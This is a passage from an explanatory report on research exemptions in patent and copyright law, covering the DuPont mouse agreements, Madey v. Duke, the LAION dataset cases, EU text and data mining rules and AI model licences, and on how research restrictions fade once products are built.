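DuPont soon relied on the "direct benefit" clause. According to Blaug and colleagues, it argued that company-sponsored research benefited the sponsor, so universities doing such work had to accept further terms. The University of California replied that sponsored research benefited the university, which owned the resulting patents and insisted on freedom to publish. NIH sided with the university in October 2003, but DuPont had not conceded by the following June. The agreement was more durable than a public promise because DuPont could not withdraw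 it alone. But the two sides had not defined "direct benefit", its most important phrase, and DuPont could use the uncertainty to press for fees from universities that did not want to risk their research.

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) used the two agreements to measure the effect of reopening access. It tracked citations to 2,171 papers, each describing a new research mouse. For comparison, it used two groups of mice that the agreements did not affect, mice with natural mutations and "knock-out" mice. Scientists make knock-out mice by deleting a gene, using a method that the University of Utah had patented, though the university never tried to enforce the patent.

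| Type of mouse | Patent | How academics got it before the agreements | Papers | Change in yearly citations afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cre-lox | DuPont's own | Informally from colleagues, or under DuPont's licence | 28 | +47% |
| OncoMouse | Harvard's, licensed to DuPont | From the Jackson Laboratory or colleagues, often without a licence | 102 | +27% |
| Knock-out | Utah's, never enforced | From repositories, at about cost | 1,895 | Comparison group |
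| Natural mutation | None | From repositories, at about cost | 146 | Comparison group |

Across both technologies, citations rose by 30 per cent relative to the comparison mice. The increase was 22 per cent in the first three years after an initial two-year lag and 43 per cent later, so a backlog of delayed projects does not fully explain it. Newcomers accounted for most of the increase. Citations from senior scientists who had never cited the mouse before rose by 38 per cent, while the 13 per cent rise among previous users could have been due to chance. The new papers also covered a wider range of subjects, judging by their keywords.

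The kind of research that grew depended on what DuPont had been restricting. After the Cre-lox agreement, citations in basic-research journals rose by 120 per cent, with no change in applied ones. For the OncoMouse, applied citations rose by 57 per cent and basic ones did not change significantly. Many scientists had struggled to get Cre-lox mice at all. Scientists could already get an OncoMouse from the Jackson Laboratory, but anyone hoping to develop a treatment with it faced DuPont's claim on the product.

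The Cre-lox result rests on only 28 papers, and the technique may simply have been coming into fashion. Before the agreements, citations to the affected mice followed much the same path as citations to knock-out mice, which counts against that explanation, but the year-by-year estimates were imprecise. The published version, by Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), also found that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. Even so, DuPont might have invested less in Cre-lox if it had expected to give the technique away.

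### Patents, possession and publication counts

The knock-out mice show that a patent may matter little if its owner doesn't enforce it. Conversely, a scientist can withhold an unpatented cell line by not answering requests for it. Cohen and Walsh (2008), in *Real Impediments to Academic Biomedical Research*, conclude that academics exclude one another mainly by keeping secrets and not sharing materials, and rarely through patents.

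Contracts for research materials help to explain how citations could fall by 10 to 20 per cent after a patent grant when only about 1 per cent of researchers reported patent trouble. A university that patents a discovery may also attach a stricter contract to the materials, and a scientist put off by the contract would not necessarily blame the patent. When Walsh and colleagues asked respondents about the last major project they had considered and not pursued, 10 per cent said the terms for research materials were an important reason, and 3 per cent said patents were. Some scientists may also keep using a patented finding but stop citing it, in which case the fall in citations overstates the harm.

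Publication counts are a poor measure of sharing, because a scientist can publish many papers and still refuse to provide what others need to build on them. In the survey by Walsh and colleagues, each additional paper a scientist had published was associated with about 8 per cent more refusals. So Azoulay and colleagues may be right that patenting does not reduce publication, even though Campbell's geneticists were right to complain.

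### How much of this applies to AI

AI model weights are more like research materials, such as lab mice, than like patents. An outsider who has read a paper about a model may still be unable to use it, because making another one takes data and a great deal of computing power. The biologists in Walsh's survey likewise asked for materials mostly to save the time or cost of making their own. A lab could keep OpenAI's 2015 promise to share its patents and still leave outsiders with very little they could use. A promise to release weights or training data is worth much more to outsiders, but a lab gives up more by fulfilling it.

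Biologists' most common excuse for not sharing was that it took too much work. That excuse is weaker for AI, because copying a file of weights takes almost no work, whereas someone has to breed and ship a mouse. Competition is probably a better guide to what AI labs will do, since biologists shared less when more laboratories were chasing the same result. Free access to AI models may also bring in fewer newcomers than free access to mice did in genetics. A laboratory that could keep ordinary mice could keep a Cre-lox mouse, but most university groups cannot afford the hardware that the largest models need.

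The mouse and gene studies also treat less follow-on research as a harm, which is reasonable for mice used in cancer research. But withholding a model that could help someone carry out a cyberattack is meant to prevent some uses. These studies can suggest how much research a closed model might prevent, but not whether closing it was a mistake.

Most of the evidence comes from universities that depend on public grants. NIH could negotiate with DuPont on behalf of a large part of the field, but no public funder is in a similar position with a company that trains models with its own money, and Bayh-Dole does not apply to such work. Even within universities, computer scientists may behave differently. *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists*, a survey of doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, found that withholding was a bigger problem in the life sciences than in computer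 science, though the survey predates today's AI companies.

Celera is perhaps the closest precedent, since it controlled valuable data by contract and for a limited time. Some AI developers might promise to release a model once it is no longer their best. Celera's restrictions had a lasting effect even though gene sequences stay accurate. A two-year-old language model would be far behind the current ones, so outside researchers would lose more from the same delay.

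## Does patent law protect research that may lead to a product?

United States patent law mostly does not protect such research, except for work aimed at getting a drug or medical device approved. Germany and many other European countries protect experiments on a patented invention, even when the experimenters hope to make money from them. None of these countries lets a research group sell the invention without the patent owner's permission. American biologists who ignored patents were therefore relying more on owners' reluctance to sue than on a legal right.

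American patent law forbids making, using or selling a patented invention without permission, and running it in a laboratory counts as using it. A *research exemption* is a rule that permits some of these uses. The United States has two, one made by judges and one by Congress.

### From "philosophical experiments" to "legitimate business"

The judge-made exemption, usually called the experimental-use defence, began with a passing remark. In 1813 the owners of a patent on a machine for making cotton and wool cards sued William Cutter for copying it. Justice Joseph Story said that Congress could never have meant to punish someone who built a patented machine "merely for philosophical experiments", or to check that it worked. ("Philosophical" then meant roughly "scientific".) The remark did not help Cutter, who had not claimed to be experimenting, as the US Department of Justice noted in its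 brief *Duke University v. Madey* (2003). *Whittemore et al. v. Cutter*, from the Massachusetts circuit court, reports that the jury at a retrial found he had made the machine but not used it. The jury awarded $350 in damages, though Story had told the jurors that making the machine warranted only nominal damages.

Later judges kept the defence narrow. In 1861 one limited it to experiments done out of curiosity or for amusement. In 1976 a court refused it to the federal government, which had tested patented rotor systems on helicopters. The court's reason was that the government had also built the helicopters for its ordinary work. The Justice Department knew of only one reported decision that used the defence to excuse a research institution's work, a 1935 case about equipment at the Colorado School of Mines. An appeals court reversed that decision on other grounds.

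The leading modern case began as a dispute between Duke University and John Madey, a physicist who owned two patents on equipment for free-electron lasers. Duke recruited him from Stanford in 1988, and he moved his laboratory there the following year. In 1997 Duke removed him as the laboratory's director. Duke said he had managed it badly, while Madey said he had objected to Duke's plans to use the equipment for research outside the terms of its government funding. He resigned in 1998, Duke kept running the lasers, and he sued.

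The trial court ruled for Duke, partly because Duke's patent policy stated that the university did not do research "principally for the purpose of developing patents and commercial applications". The court thought that Madey had not proved otherwise.

The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, disagreed in *Madey v. Duke University* (2002). It accepted that the defence still existed, but held that Duke had to prove it qualified. It also thought the trial court had given too much weight to Duke's non-profit status. The defence would fail if Duke's use of the lasers furthered its "legitimate business", whether or not that business made money. A university's business includes educating its students and faculty. Research with no commercial application can help with that, and can also raise the university's status and attract grants, students and staff.

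Under this test, a use that furthers the university's business qualifies only if it is "solely for amusement, to satisfy idle curiosity, or for strictly philosophical inquiry". The court added in a footnote that Duke was "not shy" about licensing its own patents for substantial revenue. But its main argument did not depend on that revenue, so a university that never licensed anything could also fail the test.

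The Federal Circuit sent the case back without finding Duke liable. The trial court had to apply the narrower test and consider whether Duke had used the lasers on the government's behalf. If Duke had done so with the government's consent, Madey would have had to seek compensation from the government instead. The appeals court declined to decide whether a research grant amounts to consent, because nobody had analysed the terms of Duke's grant.

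Duke asked the Supreme Court to intervene, arguing that the ruling "seals the coffin on the experimental use exception for private universities", as Miller (2003) reports in *Sealing the Coffin on the Experimental Use Exception*. The US Department of Justice read the ruling more mildly. It argued that if doing research were enough to disqualify a university, the appeals court would have had no reason to ask whether Duke's use was philosophical inquiry. That is a fair point about the wording, but it is hard to think of a serious university project that would pass the test, because even a physicist who runs a laser purely out of curiosity may publish the results and help Duke win its next grant.

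The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2003. By then the Department of Energy had said one of the disputed lasers belonged to the government and had asked Duke to send it to the University of Hawaii, where Madey now worked.

Lawyers disagreed about how much the ruling had changed. *The Looming Crisis Over the Research Use Exception To Patent Infringement*, a practitioner's article on FindLaw, says that nobody had questioned the right to study a patented invention until the 1980s. Saunders (2003), in *Renting Space on the Shoulders of Giants*, thought that the ruling narrowed an exception that courts had always interpreted narrowly. The older cases support Saunders, since few defendants had won by invoking the exception. Universities may have felt safe mainly because few patent owners had sued them over their research.

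### The exemption for drug approval

Congress created the other American exemption after a dispute over Roche's sleeping pill Dalmane. Roche owned the patent on the pill's active ingredient. Bolar, a generic drug maker, obtained five kilograms of the ingredient from a foreign manufacturer before the patent expired, according to Casebriefs' *Roche Products, Inc. v. Bolar Pharmaceutical Co., Inc*. Bolar wanted the ingredient for tests that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required for approval. In 1984 the Federal Circuit held that these tests infringed the patent because Bolar had an obvious commercial purpose.

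The decision would have given patent owners extra years without competition, because rivals would have had to wait until a patent expired to start testing generic drugs. Approval of a generic drug took more than two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Preclinical Use of Patented Inventions in Drug Research* (2005). Later in 1984, Congress let companies and researchers use patented inventions without permission, but only in ways "reasonably related to the development and submission of information" for drug regulators. The Supreme Court extended this exemption to medical devices in 1990.

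It remained unclear how early in a project the exemption began. Merck KGaA, a German drug company, began funding David Cheresh at the non-profit Scripps Research Institute in 1988. In 1994 Cheresh reversed tumour growth in chicken embryos with a peptide from Merck that blocked the growth of new blood vessels. The following year Merck pledged $6 million for a three-year programme meant to end with an application to test a drug on people. Integra, whose patents covered the peptide, offered Merck a licence. Merck declined, and Integra sued in 1996.

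The trial court held that the judge-made defence covered the work done before 1995. Merck had to rely on the statute for the later work, but the jury decided that the experiments were not closely enough connected to FDA approval and awarded Integra $15 million. The Federal Circuit agreed that Merck was liable, reasoning that Scripps had been looking for promising compounds rather than testing one for the FDA.

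In *Merck KGaA v. Integra Lifesciences I, Ltd* (2005), the US Supreme Court unanimously threw out the lower court's ruling and sent the case back. It held that the exemption can cover laboratory and animal tests, including tests of compounds that the company later abandons. Drug developers cannot know which candidates will succeed, so a rule that protected only the successful ones would be of little use. To qualify, the developer must have a reasonable basis for believing that the compound may produce a particular effect through a particular biological process, and the research must be of a kind that would belong in an FDA submission if it succeeded.

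Basic research, done without a particular drug in mind, is still outside the exemption. The Congressional Research Service notes that the court also left open whether the exemption covers research tools, such as cell lines and laboratory equipment, which scientists use to study other things. Together with *Madey*, the decision means that a scientist who tests a patented compound as a possible drug, with company funding, may be safer from a patent suit than one who studies the same compound only to understand it.

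### Research on an invention and research with it

Since 1981, German law has also exempted "acts done for experimental purposes relating to the subject matter of the patented invention" from patent infringement. According to *Research Exception in Germany*, an official account from the World Intellectual Property Organization, the country's Federal Court of Justice counts any planned action to gain knowledge as an experiment, whatever the motive. In two rulings in the 1990s, the court accepted a clinical trial of whether a patented drug could treat other diseases, and then trials meant to produce data for marketing approval, even though the companies hoped to profit. But the exemption does not cover tests that only explore demand, prices or distribution, or trials much larger than the scientific question requires.

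The German exemption also requires that the experiment study the invention itself, rather than use it as a tool to study something else. Suppose a company patents a microscope. A laboratory may build a copy to find out why the images blur, but it needs permission to use the copy to look at cells. Duke might therefore have needed permission in Germany too. The court record did not show what it was using Madey's lasers for, and if they were just a source of light for other experiments, the exemption would not have covered them.

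The same wording appears in the European Patent Office's text of the *Agreement on a Unified Patent Court*, the treaty that created a patent court shared by many EU countries. The treaty exempts private acts only if they are non-commercial, but does not set that condition for experiments. It has a separate exemption for tests needed to approve certain medicines, which Europeans call the "Bolar" exemption after the American case.

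British law has similar exemptions, but British judges have been stricter about what counts as an experiment. According to Bird & Bird's *A guide to the UPC and the UP*, the Court of Appeal has suggested that showing a third party that a product works may not qualify. A laboratory that has finished its tests and is now demonstrating its product to investors should probably not rely on the exemption.

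The EU has widened its Bolar exemption as part of a reform of medicines law. The European Parliament approved the change on 25 November 2026 (Managing Intellectual Property, *EU Pharma Package definitively approved*, 2026), and the reform enters into force on 23 December (RAPS, *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month*, 2026). Stief (2026) explains in *EU Bolar reform* that companies will be able to do more of the regulatory preparation for entering the market, beyond the studies needed for marketing approval. They still cannot begin commercial exploitation while the patent is in force.

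### One project at three stages

Suppose a company has American and German patents on an AI system that finds tumours in medical scans, and that any such system needs FDA approval before it can be sold in the United States. A university laboratory builds its own copy to learn why the system misses tumours in images from older scanners. A sponsor then pays the laboratory to improve the system and gather evidence for approval. Finally, a spinout sells the improved version, which still uses the patented method. The table applies the rules above, assuming that courts would treat software much as they have treated drugs.

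| Stage | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| University experiment | Probably not exempt, since research is part of a university's business and the laboratory is not yet preparing anything for the FDA | Exempt, as an experiment on the invention |
| Sponsored project | Exempt for tests reasonably related to an FDA submission | Exempt for tests that answer real questions about the system, but not for market research |
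| Spinout's product | Not exempt | Not exempt |

If the laboratory also used someone else's patented program to label the scans, that would be research with an invention. Germany would not exempt it at any stage. In the United States it would probably infringe at the first stage, and the Supreme Court has not settled whether it would at the second. If the project were a coding assistant, which does not need FDA approval, the American column would probably read "not exempt" at every stage.

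A research exemption covers acts done for a certain purpose, so it can lapse when the purpose changes, even if the people and the code stay the same. A spinout cannot inherit a university's exemption. The earlier experiments remain lawful, but the spinout must get a licence, design around the patent or wait for it to expire. Asking for a licence early is wise, because the patent owner can demand more once a product depends on it.

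A statutory research exemption is more durable than most promises from patent owners, because neither the owner nor a later buyer of the patent can withdraw it. Moderna, for example, could withdraw its pledge not to enforce its vaccine patents. Only legislators can repeal an exemption, though judges can read it narrowly. A university that wants lasting protection for its future spinouts would still do better with a licence that it can pass on to them.

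### Should the exemption be wider?

Duke and its supporters argued that making universities get licences would hold back important research. They said a project may need permission from several patent owners, any of whom could ask for an exorbitant fee, and an owner who has already granted an exclusive licence may be unable to give permission. The US Department of Justice replied that companies face the same problems, and that research in the drug, chemical and electronics industries had grown quickly without an exemption from patent licensing. It also pointed out that a scientist who buys a patented instrument from its owner can generally use it freely.

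The department's better argument concerned research tools. Scientists are the usual customers for a patented laboratory technique, so if they can all use it free, its inventor may have almost no one left to charge. Some small biotechnology companies depend on these fees. Universities collect them too, and by 2003 they were earning more than $1 billion a year from all their patents. A broad exemption would have reduced that income, though it would also have saved universities money on the patented inventions they used.

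This is a good reason not to exempt every academic use, but it is not a reason to reject a German-style rule, which does not exempt research tools. In 1990, Congress considered a similar bill that would have exempted making or using an invention solely for research, unless research was the invention's primary purpose. A 1988 bill would have let scientists use genetically altered animals for non-commercial research, which might have spared some of them the dispute over DuPont's mice. Neither bill had become law by 2003.

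According to *Between Regional Recommendations and National Implementation*, the East African Community, a regional bloc, advises its member states to exempt both commercial and non-commercial research on patented inventions. As a compromise on patented tools, it advises letting researchers use them without the owner's permission in return for payment. All the member states studied exempt non-commercial research on inventions, but only Uganda and Zanzibar also exempt commercial research, and none has set up the payment scheme for tools.

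## What happens to research-only data and models when products are built on them?

Limits on research data and models often disappear before a product reaches the market. Some are only recommendations, and later developers leave others out when they write their own licences. Copyright law allows some copying for research, but courts judge each copier separately. If a non-profit lawfully downloads pictures for research, a company that downloads them again needs its own justification. The company may not need one if it takes over a model that researchers have trained.

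### From a list of links to a paid service

LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network) is a German non-profit that publishes free data for training AI. Gulf News' *The future of AI relies on a high school teacher's free database* describes it as the passion project of Christoph Schuhmann, who taught physics and computer science and ran LAION with a small team of volunteers. *LAION Roars* reports that its best-known dataset, LAION-5B, cost about $10,000 to assemble.

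The dataset contains the web addresses and descriptions of pictures, but not the pictures themselves. According to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), an English text of a press release from Germany's Federal Court of Justice, LAION started in 2021 with an existing American list of image addresses and descriptions. It downloaded the pictures, used software to check whether each description matched, and discarded the poor matches, which left 5.85 billion pairs of addresses and descriptions.

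Researchers at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich then used part of LAION-5B to train Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. They needed the pictures themselves, because the model is trained to turn random noise into an image that fits a caption. Their project page thanked the start-up Stability AI for "a generous compute donation", as Coding Interviews Made Simple's *Data Laundering* points out. Stability AI sold access to the model through a service called DreamStudio, and in October 2022 it announced $101 million in new investment.

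LAION had presented the dataset as a research tool and advised against using it for finished industrial products. But it released the links and captions under a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use, so companies could ignore the advice without breaching LAION's terms. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *A Knowing Machines project unpacks layers of concerns with AI datasets* names Midjourney as another commercial image generator trained partly on LAION-5B and suggests there may be hundreds more.

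The writer Andy Baio called this kind of arrangement "data laundering" in *AI Data Laundering* (2022). A company supports researchers, who copy other people's work and can defend the copying as research. The company then sells the resulting model and leaves the researchers to answer complaints about copyright or privacy. Neither the company nor the researchers ask the photographers for permission or pay them.

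LAION's defenders reply that its volunteers wanted to stop large technology companies from being the only ones with so much training data. Researchers have used LAION-5B in hundreds of academic projects, so the research purpose was not a pretext. Laundering also usually means hiding where something came from, but LAION published its list, so photographers could look for their own work. OpenAI published no such list for its image generator, DALL-E 2.

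This is a good defence of LAION but a weaker one of Stability AI, which could have honoured photographers' objections regardless of what its suppliers had done. Stability AI did announce in December 2022 that artists could opt out of having their work used to train a later version of its model.

### Research mining and general mining in Europe

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for *text and data mining*, which means using software to extract information, such as patterns, from digital text or data. Article 3 lets research organisations, and cultural institutions such as libraries, copy works for mining in scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Copyright owners cannot opt out of this exception, even by contract. Article 4 lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for mining, including for profit, unless the owner opts out. German law recognises an opt-out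 for online works only if it is machine-readable.

Article 3 is mainly for non-profit and public-interest bodies. An organisation cannot rely on it if a company has decisive influence over the organisation and gets preferential access to its results.

The photographer Robert Kneschke tested both exceptions in the German courts by suing LAION for an injunction. LAION had downloaded a preview of one of his pictures from a stock agency's website, whose terms banned "automated programs". In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim, holding that the research exception covered the download. It suspected that the agency's ban was a valid opt-out, in which case Article 4 would not have helped LAION.

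On 10 December 2025 the Hamburg appeal court also ruled for LAION, but held that both exceptions applied. According to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted*, Kneschke had not proved that software in 2021 could reliably interpret a ban written in ordinary language. The court left open whether such a ban would count now that software can interpret text much better. A developer who downloads the same picture in 2026 may therefore have to obey a ban that LAION could ignore.

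The appeal court also considered whether business connections had made LAION commercial. LAION had received computing power and a $5,000 payment for data access, and some of its members worked for companies such as Google and Stability AI. The judges held that none of this gave companies control over the research, and that companies' later use of the free dataset did not make LAION commercial. Freshfields' *AI Training & Copyright Part 2* (2026) adds that the court saw no evidence of any company getting privileged access to the results. The laundering charge is therefore hard to prove in court, because outsiders seldom see the agreements between a company and the researchers it supports.

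The Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026. Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training* reports that the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that downloading the picture was copying and stressed that the case concerned only the making of the dataset. Kneschke's lawyer argued that data mining means analysing large amounts of data, whereas LAION had compared one picture at a time with one caption. LAION's lawyer called it a textbook example of data mining.

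Days later, Preiss (2026) reported in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* that the court was poised to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the German court's decision. A referral would probably delay the final answer by more than a year.

Because LAION-5B holds only links, anyone who trains a model on it has to download the pictures again. The table shows how the Hamburg appeal ruling would apply to each step, assuming that training a model counts as mining.

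| Step | Exception available | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A non-profit downloads pictures to check captions | Article 3 or Article 4 | Under Article 3, control by a company with preferential access; under Article 4, a valid opt-out |
| A university downloads pictures to train a research model | Article 3 or Article 4 | The same |
| A company downloads pictures to train a product | Article 4 only | A valid opt-out in place at the time of the download |
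| A company takes over finished weights | Perhaps none needed | A ruling that the weights themselves contain copies |

Courts disagree about whether training an AI model counts as text and data mining. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German music-rights society. According to a summary in Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's legal database, the copyright exception for text and data mining covers copies made while assembling training data but not copies made during training. The case has gone to appeal.

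Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the EU's Court of Justice but whose opinions don't bind its judges, reached the opposite conclusion on 3 November 2026, in a dispute between a Hungarian publisher and Google. He thinks the mining exception generally permits training, according to the Court's summary, *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026). But he advised the judges not to rule on the point, because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. He also warns in the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that some of his views on such hypothetical questions are provisional.

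Courts also disagree about whether a trained model's weights contain copies of its training data. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the English High Court held in November 2025 that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy", because its weights did not store the pictures. Getty had already dropped its claim about the training, for lack of evidence that it took place in Britain. The Munich court, however, found that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorized.

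The difference may be partly factual. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues tried to make Stable Diffusion reproduce 350,000 of the pictures that appeared most often in its training data. They recovered only about a hundred near-copies, so most photographers would probably struggle to show that the weights contain their work.

The laundering charge is most persuasive here because Article 3 restricts the purposes for which researchers may copy pictures, but not what a company may do with the resulting model. If the weights contain no copies of the pictures, selling the model involves no copying that the company would have to justify.

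### Commercial purpose in American fair use

The United States has no separate copyright exception for data mining. Courts decide whether unlicensed copying is *fair use* by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial; the kind of work; the amount copied; and the effect on the market for the work. A commercial purpose counts against the user, but less so if the use is "transformative", meaning it has a new purpose or character.

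A business cannot justify copying just by pointing to its customers' or suppliers' educational or research purposes. In 1996 a federal appeals court ruled against Michigan Document Services, a copy shop that sold photocopied course readings, even though students bought them to study. By the same reasoning, LAION's research purpose would not excuse copying by Stability AI.

The first American appeals ruling on AI training went against Ross Intelligence, a small competitor of Thomson Reuters, whose material it had copied. Ross had built a search tool for lawyers from material based on the headnotes in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Headnotes are editors' short summaries of the legal points in a case. Bloomberg Government's *AI Fair-Use Ruling Lays First Marker as OpenAI, Meta Cases Loom* reports that the trial judge found the copying was not transformative and would hurt Westlaw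 commercially.

The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that decision on 29 September 2026 and called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) welcomed the ruling on behalf of a copyright owners' group. Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court should not have treated the headnotes as copyrighted. Ross's tool did not generate text, so a chatbot maker could argue that its use is more transformative.

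In June 2025, two California judges had already ruled for much larger businesses, holding that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books when training their language models. IPWatchdog's *Training Data on Trial* (2025) notes that the authors suing Meta had failed to show lost sales. But the judge in that case warned that training without permission would often be unlawful if authors could prove that AI-written books were damaging their market. JD Supra's *Out of the Shadow Library* (2026) points out that the rulings also do not protect companies that acquire works unlawfully. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books.

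In these cases, the courts gave more weight to whether a product replaced the copied work than to whether it was sold. LAION would therefore have a fairly strong defence in an American court, as would a university that trained a model for research. Stability AI's defence would be weaker, because a customer might generate an image instead of buying a stock photograph. The US Copyright Office took a similar view in a May 2025 report. It thought fair use was likely to cover non-commercial research if the resulting model could not reproduce parts of the works, and unlikely to cover copying from pirate sites to make competing content.

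More rulings should follow. In the main group of lawsuits against OpenAI, the judge gave the parties until 6 November 2026 to finish their written arguments on issues they want decided without a trial, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026).

### The AI Act's research exclusions

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety and transparency, also treats research differently from products. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of any AI, even a commercial product, until someone places it on the market or puts it into service. This second exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Both provisions have applied since 2 February 2025.

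Suppose a university develops software that decides which emergency patients a hospital should treat first. While the researchers test it on old records, Article 2(8) excludes their work, but that exclusion doesn't cover tests on patients as they arrive. If they only use the software to study why such systems make mistakes, Article 2(6) could exclude it indefinitely. If a spinout sells it to hospitals, neither exclusion applies, and the spinout must meet the requirements for high-risk systems. These include documenting the training data, which may be difficult if the university kept poor records.

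The legal scholar Liane Colonna argued in *The AI Act's Research Exemption* that an earlier draft of the Act invited *regulatory arbitrage*, in which people arrange their work to fall under the lightest rules. Public and private bodies now often do research together, so a company could describe product development as research or place it with a university partner.

According to the final Act's preamble, a product must comply once it reaches the market, even if it came out of excluded research. Companies can therefore use arbitrage to delay most of the Act's requirements, but should not be able to avoid them permanently. Researchers can still harm people before a product reaches the market, for example by collecting pictures of their faces, though EU data protection law continues to apply. The Act also regulates systems and models, so it has little effect on a group like LAION that publishes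 only a dataset.

It is less clear what happens when a company takes over a research model. Companies that market general-purpose models in the EU must have a policy for respecting Article 4 opt-outs. A university relying on Article 3 can lawfully train on works whose owners have opted out, and a company that takes over the model cannot easily remove those works from the weights. The company could retrain the model without them, but that might cost more than it saved by starting from the university's model.

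### How often people follow the terms

People may continue to use a dataset after its owner withdraws it. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited three datasets for recognizing faces or people. One was DukeMTMC, surveillance footage that Duke University researchers had recorded on campus. Another was MS-Celeb-1M, celebrity photographs that Microsoft had gathered from the web. Duke and Microsoft withdrew these two datasets in 2019 after criticism, but hundreds of later papers used them, often through copies or modified versions that other people had posted.

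The study also found that developers had released models under licences that allowed commercial use, even though the models were trained on non-commercial datasets. This was not always a clear breach, because the dataset licences often did not specify whether their limits applied to trained models.

LAION had a similar problem when it withdrew its own datasets. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 3,200 images of suspected child sexual abuse in the LAION database, and LAION temporarily took its datasets down (Fortune, 2023). It released a cleaned version of LAION-5B in August 2024, but by then companies had been selling the output of models trained on the original for two years.

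Some developers may break licence terms without ever seeing them. Longpre and colleagues traced the licences of more than 1,800 text datasets in *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023). They found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70 per cent of the time and had error rates above 50 per cent.

*Consent in Crisis* (2024), by the same group, audited restrictions on 14,000 web domains. Websites post instructions to automated programs in a file called robots.txt. In C4, a large collection of web text used to train language models, these files fully restricted about 5 per cent of the text, while terms of service restricted 45 per cent. The Hamburg court left open whether ordinary-language terms now count as machine-readable. If they do, European copyright owners may have opted out far more text than robots.txt files suggest.

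*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) followed licences further towards finished products, covering 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, and 140,000 software projects on GitHub. In 35.5 per cent of cases where developers used a model in an application, they removed restrictive terms by choosing a more permissive licence. The researchers also built a prototype checker that could resolve 86.4 per cent of the licence conflicts in applications, so many of these conflicts may be fairly easy to fix once found.

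Restrictions also disappear when developers adapt one model to make another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced such adaptations among about two million models on Hugging Face. The licence on Google's Gemma models banned certain uses, but developers who changed it most often chose the Apache or MIT licence, neither of which has such bans. The study interprets this as a sign that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal action. Developers could also have been careless, picking a familiar licence from a menu without reading the old one. These studies compare only licences, so they cannot show how many people went on to use a model for something its maker had banned.

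### Behavioural use clauses

A *behavioural use clause* forbids listed uses of a model and requires anyone who passes the model on to impose the same bans. Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) are the best-known licences built around such clauses, and Meta's Llama licences contain similar bans. The RAIL licence for the original Stable Diffusion allows commercial use but forbids, among other things, exploiting children, harassing people, giving medical advice and using the model for law enforcement.

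The licence lets a company adapt the model, share it or offer it as an online service. In return, the company must include the bans as an enforceable term in its agreements with users, and tell them that the bans apply. Any user who adapts the model and passes it on has the same duty. The licence also covers a new model trained on Stable Diffusion's output to imitate it.

This arrangement fails if one developer leaves the bans out of its licence. Suppose a university licenses a model to company A, which adapts it and gives it to company B under the MIT licence. B then sells it to a police force. The university can sue A for breach of contract, but it has no contract with B, which may not know about the bans.

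The university might still sue B for copyright infringement, since A could not grant permission it did not have. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court accepted that breaking the conditions of an open-source software licence can infringe copyright. But copyright protects human expression, and a computer sets a model's weights automatically during training. If courts decide that nobody owns copyright in weights, the university will have no such claim against B.

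Breaches are also hard to detect, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can run them on a private computer, where the licensor cannot monitor their use. And a company can avoid the bans altogether by training its own model from LAION's links, which come without those bans.

People harmed by a breach of a use clause are not parties to the licence, but they could argue that the clause was meant to benefit them. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit, made a similar argument in a 2021 lawsuit against the television maker Vizio, claiming that buyers of a television can enforce the open-source licence on its software. Victims of harassment or discrimination may have other legal claims. A use clause matters more when the use it bans is otherwise legal, and victims may then have no other claim if the licensor doesn't enforce it.

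The original Stable Diffusion licence names two of the model's researchers, Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, as the main copyright holders. They later co-founded Black Forest Labs, which sells competing image models, so they have little commercial reason to enforce the original model's licence. Stability AI has since released newer models under its own licence, which requires businesses with more than $1 million in annual revenue to pay. It has a much stronger incentive to enforce that requirement, because it loses revenue when businesses ignore it.

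## What happens when a research group becomes a company?

A company started by researchers takes on few of their old promises. It must keep any that the university wrote into its licence, but it can usually ignore the rest. Universities have become fairly good at protecting other academics' right to use an invention, but they seldom ask a company for anything that would cost it much money. AI groups may not need a licence if their code is already public, so how open they stay depends mostly on what their new owners want.

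### How a university builds a spinout

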